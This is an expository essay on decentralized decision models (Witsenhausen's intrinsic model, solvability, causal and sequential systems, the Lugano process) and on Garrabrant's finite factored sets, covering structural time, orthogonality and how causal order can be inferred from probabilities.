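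A manager who decides every night for a week counts as seven decision-makers. Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, points out that this is true even if she remembers everything. The model then represents her memory as what each night's decision-maker knows about the earlier ones.

The *product space* is the set of all combinations of one state of nature with one act for each decision-maker. If a coin can land heads or tails, and Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

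A partition of this space represents what a decision-maker knows. Suppose there is no coin, and Alice sees Bob's act but he knows nothing about hers. The combinations are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with Alice's act written first. Bob's partition has one part, which contains all four. Alice's has two parts, {00, 10} and {01, 11}, because she knows only what Bob did.

Alice can tell whether an event has happened if it consists of whole parts of her partition. The four such events are "Bob plays 0", "Bob plays 1", the whole space and the empty event, and together they form her information field. In a finite space, the partition and the field contain the same information. Partitions also make it easy to see what people would know if they pooled their information. *Universal Decision Models* (Mahadevan, 2021) gives an example with nine states of nature. One unit in a network can distinguish only 1–3,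 4–6 and 7–9, and another only 1–4, 5–8 and 9. Together they can distinguish 1–3, 4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9.

In an infinite space, the modeller specifies the field directly, and it has to be a *sigma-field*, which contains the whole space, the complement of each of its events, and the union of any sequence of its events. This definition lets modellers leave out sets that are too irregular to have a probability. In one of Heymann and colleagues' examples, one person offers a share between 0 and 1, and another accepts or rejects it. A rule that accepts exactly the offers in one of these irregular sets does not count as a plan, because it might have no expected utility.

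### When plans fit together

A plan assigns one act to each part of the decision-maker's partition. Alice, who sees Bob's act, has four plans: copy him, do the opposite, always play 0 or always play 1. Bob has two, since his partition has one part.

In a tree, we find the outcome by following the branches from the root. Here there is no root. An outcome is a combination in which everybody does what their plan prescribes, given what everybody does. If ω is the state of nature, u the list of all the acts and λ_a the plan of decision-maker a, then every a must satisfy

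u_a = λ_a(ω, u)

These are simultaneous equations, so they may have one solution, several or none. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the other's act. If both copy, 00 and 11 both fit their plans. If Alice copies and Bob does the opposite, no pair of acts fits. The "ever" and "never" plans failed in the same two ways in continuous time, but this example needs only two people with two acts each.

Witsenhausen called a system *solvable* (Heymann and colleagues prefer "playable") if every combination of plans has exactly one outcome in every state of nature. In a solvable system, nobody's information can depend on their own act. If Alice could see her own act before choosing it, she could plan to play 0 on seeing a 0 and 1 on seeing a 1, and both acts would be consistent with her plan. Witsenhausen stated this result without proof, and Heymann and colleagues later proved it. Some later work, such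 as *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), includes this condition in the model's definition. The condition does not guarantee solvability, however, since Alice and Bob's system was not solvable even though each saw only the other's act.

### Fixed orders and orders that depend on events

A system is *sequential* if its decision-makers can be put in one fixed order so that what each of them knows depends only on nature and on the acts of those who come earlier. When Alice sees Bob's act and he does not see hers, the system is sequential with Bob first. The opposite order would require Alice to know Bob's act before he chose it. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) use this method in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* to find the order of moves in games between a leader and a follower.

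If neither person sees what the other does, their moves can go in either order. The model orders moves only by who knows what, so it doesn't specify which of these happened first, whereas a tree would have to put one before the other. For example, the engineer who seals his test result in an envelope could just as well run the test after the manager has decided.

Now suppose that a coin decides who moves first, that both players see the coin, and that the second mover sees the first mover's act:

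| | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice knows | The coin | The coin and Bob's act |
| Bob knows | The coin and Alice's act | The coin |

Each player's partition divides the eight combinations into three parts, so each player has eight plans. No fixed order of moves works, because Bob has to move after Alice if the coin lands heads and before her if it lands tails. Even so, any pair of plans determines exactly one outcome for each coin result. For example, Alice might play 1 when she is first and otherwise copy Bob, while Bob plays 0 when he is first and otherwise does the opposite of Alice. Then Alice plays 1 and Bob plays 0 after heads, and both play 0 after tails.

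This system is *causal* but not sequential. In a causal system, some rule assigns an order of moves to every combination in the product space, and who moves next and what that person then knows depend only on nature and on the acts of those who have already moved. The order can therefore depend on people's acts as well as on nature. For example, a manager might decide whether the day crew or the night crew inspects a machine first.

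Witsenhausen proved that every causal system is solvable. The state of nature determines who moves first and what that person knows, and the first mover's plan then determines their act. The state and this act determine who moves second and what that person knows, and the second mover's plan determines the next act. When everybody has moved, the acts form an outcome that fits all the plans. No other outcome fits, because in the same state of nature the first mover must be the same person with the same knowledge, and so must choose the same act. The same is then true of the second mover and each one after.

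### Three players who cannot start

The converse is false, and a small example shows why. Three decision-makers, a, b and c, each choose 0 or 1, and nature plays no part. Using the same letters for their acts, suppose that

- a sees c(1 − b), which is 1 only if c plays 1 and b plays 0;
- b sees a(1 − c), which is 1 only if a plays 1 and c plays 0;
- c sees b(1 − a), which is 1 only if b plays 1 and a plays 0.

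Heymann and colleagues illustrate such a system with a story. Three people sit around a circular table with their eyes closed, and each reaches one hand to the left or right. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap. If all three reach the same way round the table, no hands meet. Otherwise exactly one pair meets, so exactly one person hears a clap.

Each player has four plans (copy the signal, do the opposite, always play 0, always play 1), which makes 64 combinations. To find the outcome, first write down what each player would do on hearing nothing. If these three acts are the same, nobody hears a clap and those acts are the outcome. If they differ, one player hears a clap and plays their response to it instead. This response does not change who hears what. For example, a hears a clap when b plays 0 and c plays 1, and b and c then hear nothing, whatever a does.

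| Plan of a | Plan of b | Plan of c | Acts on hearing nothing | Who hears a clap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Copy | Copy | 0, 0, 0 | Nobody | 0, 0, 0 |
| Opposite | Opposite | Opposite | 1, 1, 1 | Nobody | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copy | Copy | Opposite | 0, 0, 1 | a | 1, 0, 1 |
| Always 1 | Copy | Copy | 1, 0, 0 | b | 1, 1, 0 |
| Always 0 | Opposite | Copy | 0, 1, 0 | c | 0, 1, 1 |

There is never more than one outcome. In any outcome at most one player hears a clap, so the other two act as they do when they hear nothing, and those acts determine who the listener is. The system is therefore solvable.

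But nobody can move first, because a first mover's information can depend only on nature, and here each player's information depends on the other two players' acts. If a's act were already settled, the other two would have an order. When a plays 0, b always sees 0 and c sees b's act, so b can go before c. When a plays 1, c always sees 0 and b sees the opposite of c's act, so c can go before b. Settling b's or c's act would likewise give the remaining two players an order.

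Heymann and colleagues trace the example to Theorem 2 of Witsenhausen's 1971 paper. Their version goes around the table in the opposite direction. They check only plans that copy or reverse the signal, but the argument above also covers constant plans.

### The same system in physics

Baumeler and Wolf reached this example through physics in *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order* (2015). They imagine several laboratories that obey ordinary probability theory inside, with no fixed order in time outside them. Each laboratory receives a value from its environment, applies an arbitrary operation to it, and sends a value back. The only requirement on the environment is that no choice of operations leads to a contradiction or leaves the result undetermined. In a companion paper, *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points* (2015),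 they prove that a deterministic environment meets this requirement if and only if every choice of operations has exactly one solution. If the laboratories are treated as decision-makers and the values they receive as their information, this condition is Witsenhausen's solvability.

With two laboratories, one always receives a constant and so can go first. The intrinsic model gives a short proof of this. Suppose Alice can distinguish two of Bob's acts, y and y′, and Bob can distinguish two of Alice's, x and x′. Alice plans to do x if she sees y and x′ otherwise, and Bob plans to do y if he sees x and y′ otherwise. Then x with y fits both plans, and so does x′ with y′.

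Baumeler and Wolf used a computer to list the possible deterministic environments for three laboratories that exchange single bits, and found 744. In 64 of these, no laboratory receives a constant, and all 64 are the clapping game with different labels. Physicists now call deterministic environments of this kind process functions, and they call the clapping game's environment the Lugano process.

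Baumeler and Wolf also found environments that are consistent only on average. In one, three laboratories form a ring, and a single fair coin decides whether they all receive their neighbour's value or its opposite. If all three pass on what they receive, the ring has two solutions when the values are unchanged and none when they are reversed, an average of one. Any bias in the coin would change that average. Witsenhausen's definition excludes such cases because it requires exactly one solution for each outcome of the coin. *Nonclassicality in correlations without causal order* (2023) likewise separates mixtures of contradictory loops from processes like the Lugano one.

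According to *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025), a process function is causal exactly when some party receives a constant and, whatever that party does, the remaining parties again form a causal process. This condition can be tested step by step. The Lugano process fails at the first step because no party receives a constant. If a fourth person acted first and the other three then played the clapping game, the process would fail at the second step because those three would not form a causal process.

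Leitherer, Simonov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bell scenarios encode classical non-causality* that process functions correspond one to one with the joint measurements that a certain rule builds from measurements on separate systems. Stricter rules give smaller classes of processes. Those without communication correspond to static systems, where nobody's information depends on anyone else's act. Those with a fixed order correspond to sequential systems, and those in which earlier parties may influence the order of later ones correspond to causal systems.

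### Who precedes whom

If the modeller specifies only information, precedence needs a definition. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*, take the predecessors of a decision-maker to be the smallest set of decision-makers on whom his or her information depends, much as the history of a variable in a factored set is a smallest set of factors. Let I_a be the information field of a, and let H_B contain the events that depend only on nature and the acts of group B. Then

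P(a) = the intersection of all groups B for which H_B contains I_a

When Alice sees Bob's act and Bob sees nothing, Bob is her only predecessor and he has none. If we draw an arrow to each person from each of their predecessors, the system is sequential exactly when no path of arrows returns to its start. In the coin example, Alice and Bob are each other's predecessors, so the arrows form a loop even though the system is causal. The information fields show that each arrow matters on only one side of the coin, which an ordinary graph leaves out.

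Precedence in this sense depends partly on how the modeller describes the problem. Suppose the manager decides tonight whether to service the machine, and tomorrow's crew sees only whether an alarm is on. The alarm is on with probability 0.1 after a service and 0.4 without one, so the manager is the crew's predecessor. Yüksel describes a way of rewriting such problems that goes back to Witsenhausen. In the rewritten problem, the alarm is on with probability 1/2 whatever the manager does, and the cost is multiplied by the original probability of what the crew sees, divided by 1/2. After a service, the cost is therefore multiplied by 0.2 if the alarm is on and by 1.8 if it is off. Without a service, the factors are 0.8 and 1.2. Every combination of plans has the same expected cost as in the original problem, but the manager's choice now affects only the costs and not the crew's information,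 so she is no longer a predecessor. When there are only countably many possible observations, a sequential problem always has a static version of this kind.

Heymann and colleagues use information fields to simplify causal inference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave three rules, the *do-calculus*, for working out from observations what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. Heymann and colleagues reduce these rules to a single condition, *topological separation*, which guarantees that two variables are independent given others. It requires checking only that two sets do not overlap, whereas the standard test on a graph, d-separation, requires checking every path between the variables. The two tests are equivalent on graphs without loops, but topological separation also covers systems with loops and arrows that matter only in some circumstances. In one system with loops,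 it finds an independence that an earlier method misses. The drawback is that the model is more abstract and has no arrows to look at.

A modeller turns an intrinsic model into a *game in product form* by assigning each decision-maker to a player and giving the players preferences. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (2024) uses this form because it lets a modeller change what the players know without changing the product space.

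Heymann and colleagues' main theorem about these games concerns two ways of randomising. A player can draw a complete plan at random before play starts, or randomise separately at each choice. The results can differ, as they do for the manager who forgets where she left her key. If she tosses one coin to choose between "leave it in the drawer and look there" and "leave it in the locker and look there", she always finds the key and uses each place half the time. If she tosses separately at night and in the morning, she will sometimes look in the wrong place. Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can get the same probabilities either way.

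In product form, perfect recall is a relation between information fields that requires each of a player's decision-makers to know everything the player's earlier ones knew and did. Heymann and colleagues first proved Kuhn's theorem in this form for finite games. Their 2022 paper extends it to continuous sets of acts and proves the converse, that the two ways of randomising are equivalent only if the player has perfect recall.

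### Could the clapping game happen?

Heymann and colleagues think three people could not actually play the clapping game, since each player would have to wait for information that depends on what the others do. They treat the example as a warning that a solvable system can still be impossible to carry out.

Baumeler and Wolf describe a game in which the difference can be measured. Each of three players receives a random bit and must name the signal that the clapping rule would give them if all three used their bits as acts. In the Lugano process they always win, because each player can send their own bit and answer with the signal they receive. In any ordinary order, some player has to answer before learning anything about the other bits. The correct answer for that player is 1 in only two of the eight combinations of bits, so the best guess is 0, and the group wins at most 3/4 of the time.

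Players can reproduce the outcome if they give up part of the description. Suppose they write down their plans and a referee works out the one combination of actions consistent with those plans. This requires no unusual physics, but the players never hear a clap before they act, so the equations describe only how their plans would respond to possible signals.

Alternatively, the players could put out their hands provisionally and change them in response to claps. If each starts with the act they would choose on hearing nothing, at most one of them has to change, and they then stay put. With other starting acts, they may never settle. For example, if all three copy their signals and start with 1, 0, 0, they move together to 0, 1, 0, then 0, 0, 1, then back to 1, 0, 0, and the cycle repeats. Each player also acts more than once, which makes this a different system with an ordinary order of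 moves.

Getting the signals before single, final acts would require stranger physics. *Admissible Causal Structures and Correlations* (2022) concludes that any simulation of such results has to abandon causal order, and mentions closed time-like curves, which are paths through space-time that return to their own past, and systems without a definite location in time. Solvability is therefore too weak a condition for agents in ordinary time, and a modeller should require the system to be causal.

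Even a causal system may be impossible to run exactly as described if people can tell the time. In Jakobsen and colleagues' variant of the guessing game, for example, the second player gets a turn only if the first was right. This system is causal if a player without a turn makes a move that has no effect, because the coin determines an order. But the time of a player's turn can still reveal information that her information field leaves out. Sequential systems avoid this problem because an organiser can give each decision-maker a fixed time to move.

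## Factored sets: deriving "before" from independent factors

A *factored set* is a set of possibilities with some independent features that together single out each possibility. It gives an order for all the variables that can be defined on the set. Unlike Witsenhausen's model, which derives an order of moves from what each decision-maker knows, it has no decision-makers. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) introduced the idea and showed that statistical data can sometimes reveal this order.

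Garrabrant was building on Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes, which can often determine the order of several variables from their joint probabilities. These methods start from a list of variables, and Garrabrant points out that the results depend heavily on that list. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, may be reasoning about the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start from a bare set of possibilities and consider every variable that can be defined on it. But many of these variables are functions of one another, and Pearl's methods have trouble with them.

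### Factoring a set of possibilities

A *factorization* of a set S is a collection of partitions of S, called factors, each with at least two parts. For any choice of one part from each factor, exactly one element of S belongs to all the chosen parts. A factored set is a set S together with one of its factorizations B.

The manager's problem has six possibilities, one for each combination of her act and the machine's disposition:

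| | Fails either way | Fails only if unserviced | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service tonight | Fails | Runs | Runs |
| Leave it alone | Fails | Fails | Runs |

The two rows are the parts of one factor, "service", and the three columns are the parts of another, "disposition". Any row and any column share exactly one cell, so these two partitions form a factorization.

The sizes of the factors multiply to the size of the set, here 2 × 3 = 6. A set with a prime number of elements therefore has only the trivial factorization, whose single factor puts every element in a part of its own. A set of six has 61 factorizations, the trivial one and 60 that arrange the elements in a two-by-three grid. A set of twelve has 13,638,241. The modeller picked one of the 61 by choosing "service" and "disposition", and another choice could give a different order.

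### History

A variable is also a partition, with one part for each of its values. A set of factors *generates* a variable if the values of those factors determine the value of the variable. The *history* of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that generates it. (Witsenhausen's precedence also rests on a smallest sufficient set, but a set of decision-makers.)

| Variable | History |
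|---|---|
| Whether the manager services the machine | {service} |
| Whether the machine is of the kind that never fails | {disposition} |
| Whether the machine fails | {service, disposition} |
| The total cost | {service, disposition} |
| Anything that cannot vary | { } |

Whether a machine fails depends on both its disposition and the manager's act. A machine that fails only if unserviced will run if the manager services it and fail otherwise. Among serviced machines, some fail and others run because their dispositions differ.

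There is always one smallest set of factors that generates X. To see why, suppose that C and D are two sets of factors that each generate X, and that two possibilities s and t agree on every factor common to C and D. Let r be the possibility that matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others. Since r agrees with s on C, X has the same value at r and s. Since s and t agree on the factors that C and D share, r also agrees with t on D, so X has the same value at r and t. X therefore has the same value at s and t, so the shared factors are enough to generate X. We can keep discarding factors in this way until no smaller set generates X.

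The argument works only because every combination of factor values is possible. If a machine had two gauges that always agreed, either gauge alone would determine the reading. But the two sets, each containing one gauge, would have no gauge in common, and the empty set would not determine the reading.

Garrabrant calls a mixed possibility like r a chimera, and suggests that it can represent a counterfactual. Suppose the manager didn't service the machine, and it failed because its disposition is to fail only if unserviced. To find out what would have happened if she had serviced it, we keep the disposition and change the service, and the machine runs. The question "what if the machine had run?" has no single answer, since we could change the service, the disposition or both. Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value fixes the value of every factor in its history, which is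 true of service but not of failure.

### Orthogonality and order

Two definitions follow from histories:

- X and Y are *orthogonal*, written X ⊥ Y, if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is *structurally before* Y if h(Y) contains every factor in h(X). It is strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains some factor that h(X) lacks.

Service and disposition are orthogonal, so neither is before the other, and both are strictly before failure. Orthogonality gives a simple test for a state of nature, since the manager's choice does not affect a variable that is orthogonal to service. Disposition therefore counts as a state of nature, while failure does not because it is not orthogonal to service.

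Two different variables can each be before the other. Suppose the manager's decision counts as a mistake if the other act would have cost her less. She then makes a mistake if she services a machine that fails either way or never fails, or if she leaves alone one that fails only if unserviced. Neither "mistake" nor "failure" determines the other, because some machines fail without a mistake and some run despite one. But both variables have the history {service, disposition}, so each is structurally before the other.

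Such ties are common. Six possibilities can be partitioned in 203 ways, so the model has 203 variables. One is constant, one has the history {service}, four have the history {disposition}, and the other 197 have both factors in their histories. Structural time in this model therefore has only four positions, and a set with n factors has at most 2^n positions.

Garrabrant proves that the order can also be defined without histories. X is before Y if and only if every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If X is before Y, all of X's factors are also Y's, so a variable that shares no factor with Y shares none with X. If X is not before Y, X's history contains a factor that Y's lacks, and that factor is itself a variable orthogonal to Y but not to X.

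In this sense time is a *closure property* of orthogonality. If we collect everything orthogonal to a variable, and then everything orthogonal to all of those, the second collection contains the original variable and whatever is structurally before it. For the disposition, the first collection is service and constants, and the second is the disposition itself, its coarser versions (such as "never fails" against the rest) and constants. For failure, the first collection is only constants, and since everything is orthogonal to a constant, all 203 variables are before failure. Garrabrant thinks this is a natural way to understand time and that it would make sense outside his own theory too.

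### What learning a fact does to the factors

Independent things can become dependent once we learn something about their combined effect. Suppose the manager's machine has failed. That leaves three possibilities: she serviced a machine that fails either way, she left such a machine alone, or she left alone a machine that fails only if unserviced. Her act is now evidence about the machine's disposition, because if she serviced it and it still failed, it must be the kind that fails either way.

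The history of X given an event E takes this into account. It is the smallest set of factors C that meets two conditions:

- Within E, the values of the factors in C determine the value of X.
- If we take the factors in C from one possibility in E and the remaining factors from another, the result is also in E.

The set {service} meets the first condition for the variable "service" but not the second. Combining the service from the first of the three possibilities with the disposition from the third gives a serviced machine that fails only if unserviced, which runs. Given failure, the histories of service and disposition are therefore both {service, disposition}, so the two variables are no longer orthogonal.

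X and Y are orthogonal given a variable Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if their histories have no factor in common given every value of Z. For example, failure and service are not orthogonal given the disposition. They are orthogonal given "never fails", because failure then has an empty history, but given "fails only if unserviced", both have the history {service}.

These definitions also cover variables that are functions of others. The total cost determines whether the machine failed, so given the cost, failure has an empty history and is orthogonal to itself. In general, X ⊥ X | Y if and only if Y determines X.

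### Independence in every distribution

Orthogonality concerns which factors matter and involves no probabilities. Garrabrant's *fundamental theorem* connects it to statistics. A probability distribution respects the factors if the probability of each possibility is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. The theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution and for all values x, y and z,

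P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

This is the usual definition of independence given Z, written without division so that it still makes sense when P(z) is zero.

To see why orthogonality and independence match, let s be the probability that the manager services the machine and l the probability that she leaves it alone. Let e be the probability that it fails either way and u the probability that it fails only if unserviced. The machine fails with probability e + lu, and she leaves it alone and it fails with probability l(e + u). If the two were independent, the second number would equal l times the first. The difference is

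l(e + u) − l(e + lu) = s × l × u

With s = l = 0.5 and u = 0.3, this difference is 0.075. It is zero only if she always does the same thing or if no machine is of the kind that a service can save, so service and failure are dependent for almost all choices of the probabilities. For service and disposition, the corresponding difference is zero whatever the probabilities are.

The general proof also treats the probabilities as unknowns, so that independence becomes an equation between polynomials. If the histories are disjoint, the equation always holds. The harder half is proving the converse, that the histories must be disjoint if the equation always holds. The proof does this by breaking the polynomials into pieces that do not factor further and showing that each piece corresponds to a group of factors that the condition Z ties together. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues,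 2024) gives a shorter proof and strengthens the result by showing that independence throughout any small region of the distributions is enough for orthogonality.

The theorem applies only to distributions in which the factors are independent, so choosing the factors means making an assumption about the world. If the manager tends to call the crew when she hears the bearing grind, her act and the disposition are not independent, and "service" cannot be a factor. It can still be a variable computed from factors such as the bearing's condition and her rule for responding to noises.

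### Inferring the order from data

So far the modeller has chosen the factors. Garrabrant aimed instead to start from observed probabilities and work out which orders they allow. Observations may leave out some of the structure that produced them, so a *model* of the observed possibilities is a factored set together with a function that assigns an observed possibility to each element of the set. The function may assign the same possibility to several elements, which then look the same to the observer. An analyst records which variables are orthogonal and which are not, and concludes that X is before Y only if X is strictly before Y in every model that fits the record.

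Suppose an engineer uses a cheap test for worn bearings that gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether or not the bearing is worn. If 40 per cent of bearings are worn, the probabilities are:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing worn | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Bearing sound | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Let X be the condition of the bearing, Y the test result and V whether they match, which is to say whether the test is right. The test is right with probability 0.9 in both rows, so X and V are independent. An analyst who sees only the four numbers, and has no idea which variable is a test of which, can reason as follows:

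1. X and V are independent, so take them to be orthogonal. Their histories share no factor.
2. Y and V together determine X. Every factor in X's history is therefore in the history of Y or of V.
3. By step 1, none of X's factors is in V's history, so they are all in Y's. X is before Y.
4. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of V's factors are in Y's history.
5. V varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X is strictly before Y.

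The conclusion holds in every model that fits, including those with hidden factors. The reverse conclusion would require V to be independent of Y. The two are dependent, because a positive result is right with probability 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86 and a negative one with probability 0.54 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.93.

A causal graph with only X and Y as nodes cannot settle the direction, since an arrow either way can reproduce any joint distribution of the two. Considering V, which is already one way of dividing the four possibilities, makes it possible to settle the direction. A modeller who added V as a third node could orient this pair with Pearl's methods, since X and V are independent of each other and both are related to Y. But she would have to know that V was worth adding. If she added every variable on the four possibilities to be safe, most would be functions of the others, and her graph could no longer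 represent their independences correctly.

The inference depends on the errors being symmetric. The warning light described earlier is right for 90 per cent of worn bearings but only 80 per cent of sound ones. With those numbers, no two variables are independent unless one of them is constant, and the trivial factorization, in which everything depends on one factor, fits the data. Garrabrant suggests that an analyst might still be able to infer something, though he has not developed a method. If n two-valued factors produce more than n + 1 observable possibilities, the model can generate only a small subset of the possible distributions, and finding the data in that subset would be evidence for the model.

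The reasoning extends to longer sequences. Suppose a clerk copies each test result into a log, sometimes making a mistake, and Z is the entry in the log. An analyst finds that X and V are each independent of Z once Y is known, that neither is independent of Z otherwise, and that Y does not determine Z. Garrabrant proves that X must then be strictly before Y, and Y strictly before Z.

In outline, Y's history consists of X's factors and V's factors. Knowing Y links all these factors, because a positive result from a worn bearing must be right. Any variable that depends on one of them given Y therefore depends on all of them. The log entry is orthogonal to X given Y, so given Y it depends on none of them. But it does depend on X overall, which is possible only if it depends on the result itself and every factor behind the result. The entry also depends on at least one further factor, which comes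 from the clerk's mistakes. In a causal graph on X, Y and Z alone, the arrows could run in three ways: from X through Y to Z, from Z through Y to X, or from Y to both X and Z.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) applies the two-variable argument to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. If the independence of X and V is not a numerical coincidence, X is an ancestor of Y in every such model, meaning that a path of arrows leads from X to Y. A forum post with the same title explains the result.

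### A quantity, its average and an effect of the average

Garrabrant and Pearl differ most over variables at different levels of detail. Suppose a machine has several bearings. X is the list of their temperatures, Y is the average temperature, and Z is an alarm that responds to the average, with some random error. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no causal graph captures the independences among these three variables:

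- Once we know the average, the separate temperatures tell us nothing more about the alarm, so X and Z are independent given Y.
- Once we know the separate temperatures, the average tells us nothing more, because we can calculate it. Y and Z are independent given X.
- The alarm is not independent of the temperatures and the average taken together.

The standard test for independence in a causal graph, d-separation, obeys a rule called *intersection*. If Y separates X from Z, and X separates Y from Z, then nothing connects Z to X or Y. By this rule, the first two facts would make the alarm independent of the temperatures, which contradicts the third. The obvious graph, with arrows from the temperatures to the average and from the average to the alarm, represents the first fact but not the second. An older extension of d-separation for variables that are functions of their direct causes does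 not solve this case either.

A factored set represents all three facts, using the separate temperatures and the alarm's random error as factors. Suppose there are two bearings, each at 20 or 80 degrees. If the average is 50, one is hot and the other cool, so each temperature determines the other. Given that average, X's history contains both temperature factors and Z's contains only the error. These histories are disjoint, as they are for averages of 20 and 80, so X ⊥ Z | Y. Given the temperatures, the average cannot vary and has an empty history, so Y ⊥ Z | X. Without conditioning, the histories of X, Y and Z all contain both temperature factors.

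The more usual approach is to keep a separate causal model for each level of detail and connect the models with a map. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes many such maps with one definition from category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. Under this definition, a high-level model is an abstraction of a low-level one if its mechanisms are compatible with those of the corresponding groups of low-level variables. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that researchers need two models and a map only because a single graph cannot properly represent an average alongside the numbers it summarises. However, separate models have the advantage that they define what happens when somebody intervenes at either level. Setting the average to 50 does not determine the individual temperatures, even when both are in one factored set.

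### Graphs as a special case

Garrabrant and colleagues turn any causal graph into a factored set by introducing one factor for each node and each combination of values that its direct causes can take. The factor gives the value the node would have in that case. If the graph has a single arrow from service to failure, there are three factors: whether the manager services the machine, whether it would fail if she did, and whether it would fail if she didn't.

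These factors produce eight possibilities instead of six, because they include a machine that fails only if serviced. They also make the two responses independent. At the manager's failure rates, 4 per cent of machines (0.1 × 0.4) then fail whether or not they are serviced, instead of 10 per cent. Her records fit both factored sets equally well, but the sets differ on how many of the failed machines a service would have saved.

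For variables that are nodes of the graph, A is strictly before B in structural time exactly when A is an ancestor of B. A node's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors, because its value depends on all of these. If A is an ancestor of B, then A's ancestors are also B's, so B's history contains all of A's. B's history also contains B's own factors, which are not in A's history because the graph has no loops, so A is strictly before B. Conversely, if A is strictly before B, then B's history contains A's own factors, which is possible only if A is an ancestor of B. Similarly, two groups of nodes are orthogonal given a third group exactly when the third d-separates them.

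The factored set also orders variables that are not nodes in the graph, such as sums and averages. The framework is strictly more general than graphs, because some independences have a matching factored set but no matching graph. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, which summarises Mayer's bachelor's thesis, adds a definition of interventions for factored sets built from graphs. These interventions give the same probabilities as interventions in the graph.

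### Accidental independence

The first step of the inference about the bearings treated two variables as orthogonal because they were independent in the data. The fundamental theorem does not guarantee this, since it requires independence in every distribution that respects the factors, and the analyst has observed only one. The usual defence is that variables that are not orthogonal can be independent only if the probabilities satisfy an exact equation, such as s × l × u = 0, and that this would be a remarkable coincidence.

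Such coincidences occur when two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match. Any two of the three variables are independent. But the second coin and the match together determine the first coin, so every factor in the first coin's history must also be in the history of at least one of them. If all three pairs were orthogonal, the first coin's history would share no factor with either, so it would be empty and the first coin could not vary. So no factored set makes all three pairs orthogonal. If the second coin instead lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the chance of a match is 0.51 when the first coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, so the first coin and the match are no longer independent.

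Garrabrant had hoped to infer an order among mathematical statements from the probabilities that a reasoner gives them before working them out, which would make something like the order of deliberation measurable. He lists the uniform distribution on four elements as a major obstacle. He expects that the four true-false combinations for two undecided statements will often be about equally likely, and it is not clear how to infer an order in that case.

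Near-independence is also a problem. If exactly half of the bearings are worn, the cheap test is right with probability 0.9 after either result. V is then independent of both X and Y, and the five steps lead to the impossible conclusion that X and Y are each strictly before the other. If 51 per cent are worn, the order is again well defined, but a positive result is right only 0.7 percentage points more often than a negative one. The engineer would need nearly 28,000 tests before a difference of that size was two standard errors above zero. With fewer tests, an analyst could easily record an orthogonality that isn't there.

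Exact balance can also be deliberate. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sender who encrypts a message with a string of random bits, flipping each bit of the message where the random string has a 1. The encrypted text is statistically independent of the message, meaning that neither carries information about the other, even though the sender computed one from the other. The coincidence defence doesn't apply here, because the sender chose fair bits to hide the connection. In a factored set, the message and the encrypted text still share factors, so they are not structurally independent, which would require that no common source of randomness influence both.

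### Infinite sets and long searches

Garrabrant's results require a finite set of possibilities. With infinitely many factors, there may be no smallest set of factors that generates a variable. Suppose somebody tosses infinitely many coins, and the variable is whether the number of heads is finite. Ignoring any finite number of coins doesn't change the answer, so we can always discard another factor, but we can't discard them all. If we define the variable's history as the factors common to all the generating sets, the history is empty, and the variable is orthogonal to itself even though it has two possible values. Garrabrant notes that this may be acceptable. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, an event of this kind has probability 0 or 1 whenever the tosses are independent, so it is independent of itself.

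Later work has removed much of the restriction. *the fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* proves the theorem for finitely many factors that may each have infinitely many values. *countable factored spaces* deals with countably many factors and describes how treating each part of a partition as a single point can turn a well-behaved infinite space into a badly behaved one. Mayer covers independent families of any size. When Z has infinitely many values, each value may have probability zero, so he lets the history of X given Z vary with the outcome and ignores differences of probability zero. X and Y are then independent given Z in all the relevant distributions if and only if their histories are almost surely disjoint.

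Extending factored sets to the infinite case would matter for continuous time, where no moment has a next one. Structural time uses only the relation of being before, whereas a causal graph uses arrows from each node to the next. This is one reason Garrabrant is interested in the extension.

Garrabrant also left open whether a computer could always determine if one variable is before another, given a list of orthogonalities. It could search all models up to some size, but hidden factors can make a model arbitrarily large, and he knew of no size at which the search could safely stop. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* reports that Mayer's thesis has since proved that inference is decidable. The proof does not guarantee that inference is fast, and trying every factorization would take too long, because a set of only 24 elements has about 4.5 × 10^21 of them.

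### Is it time?

Garrabrant and colleagues justify the name on the grounds that if X is structurally before Y, any process that settles the factors one at a time will settle X no later than Y, whatever the order of the factors. Failure is settled once the manager's act and the machine's disposition are both settled. Whichever of the two is settled first does not always determine failure by itself.

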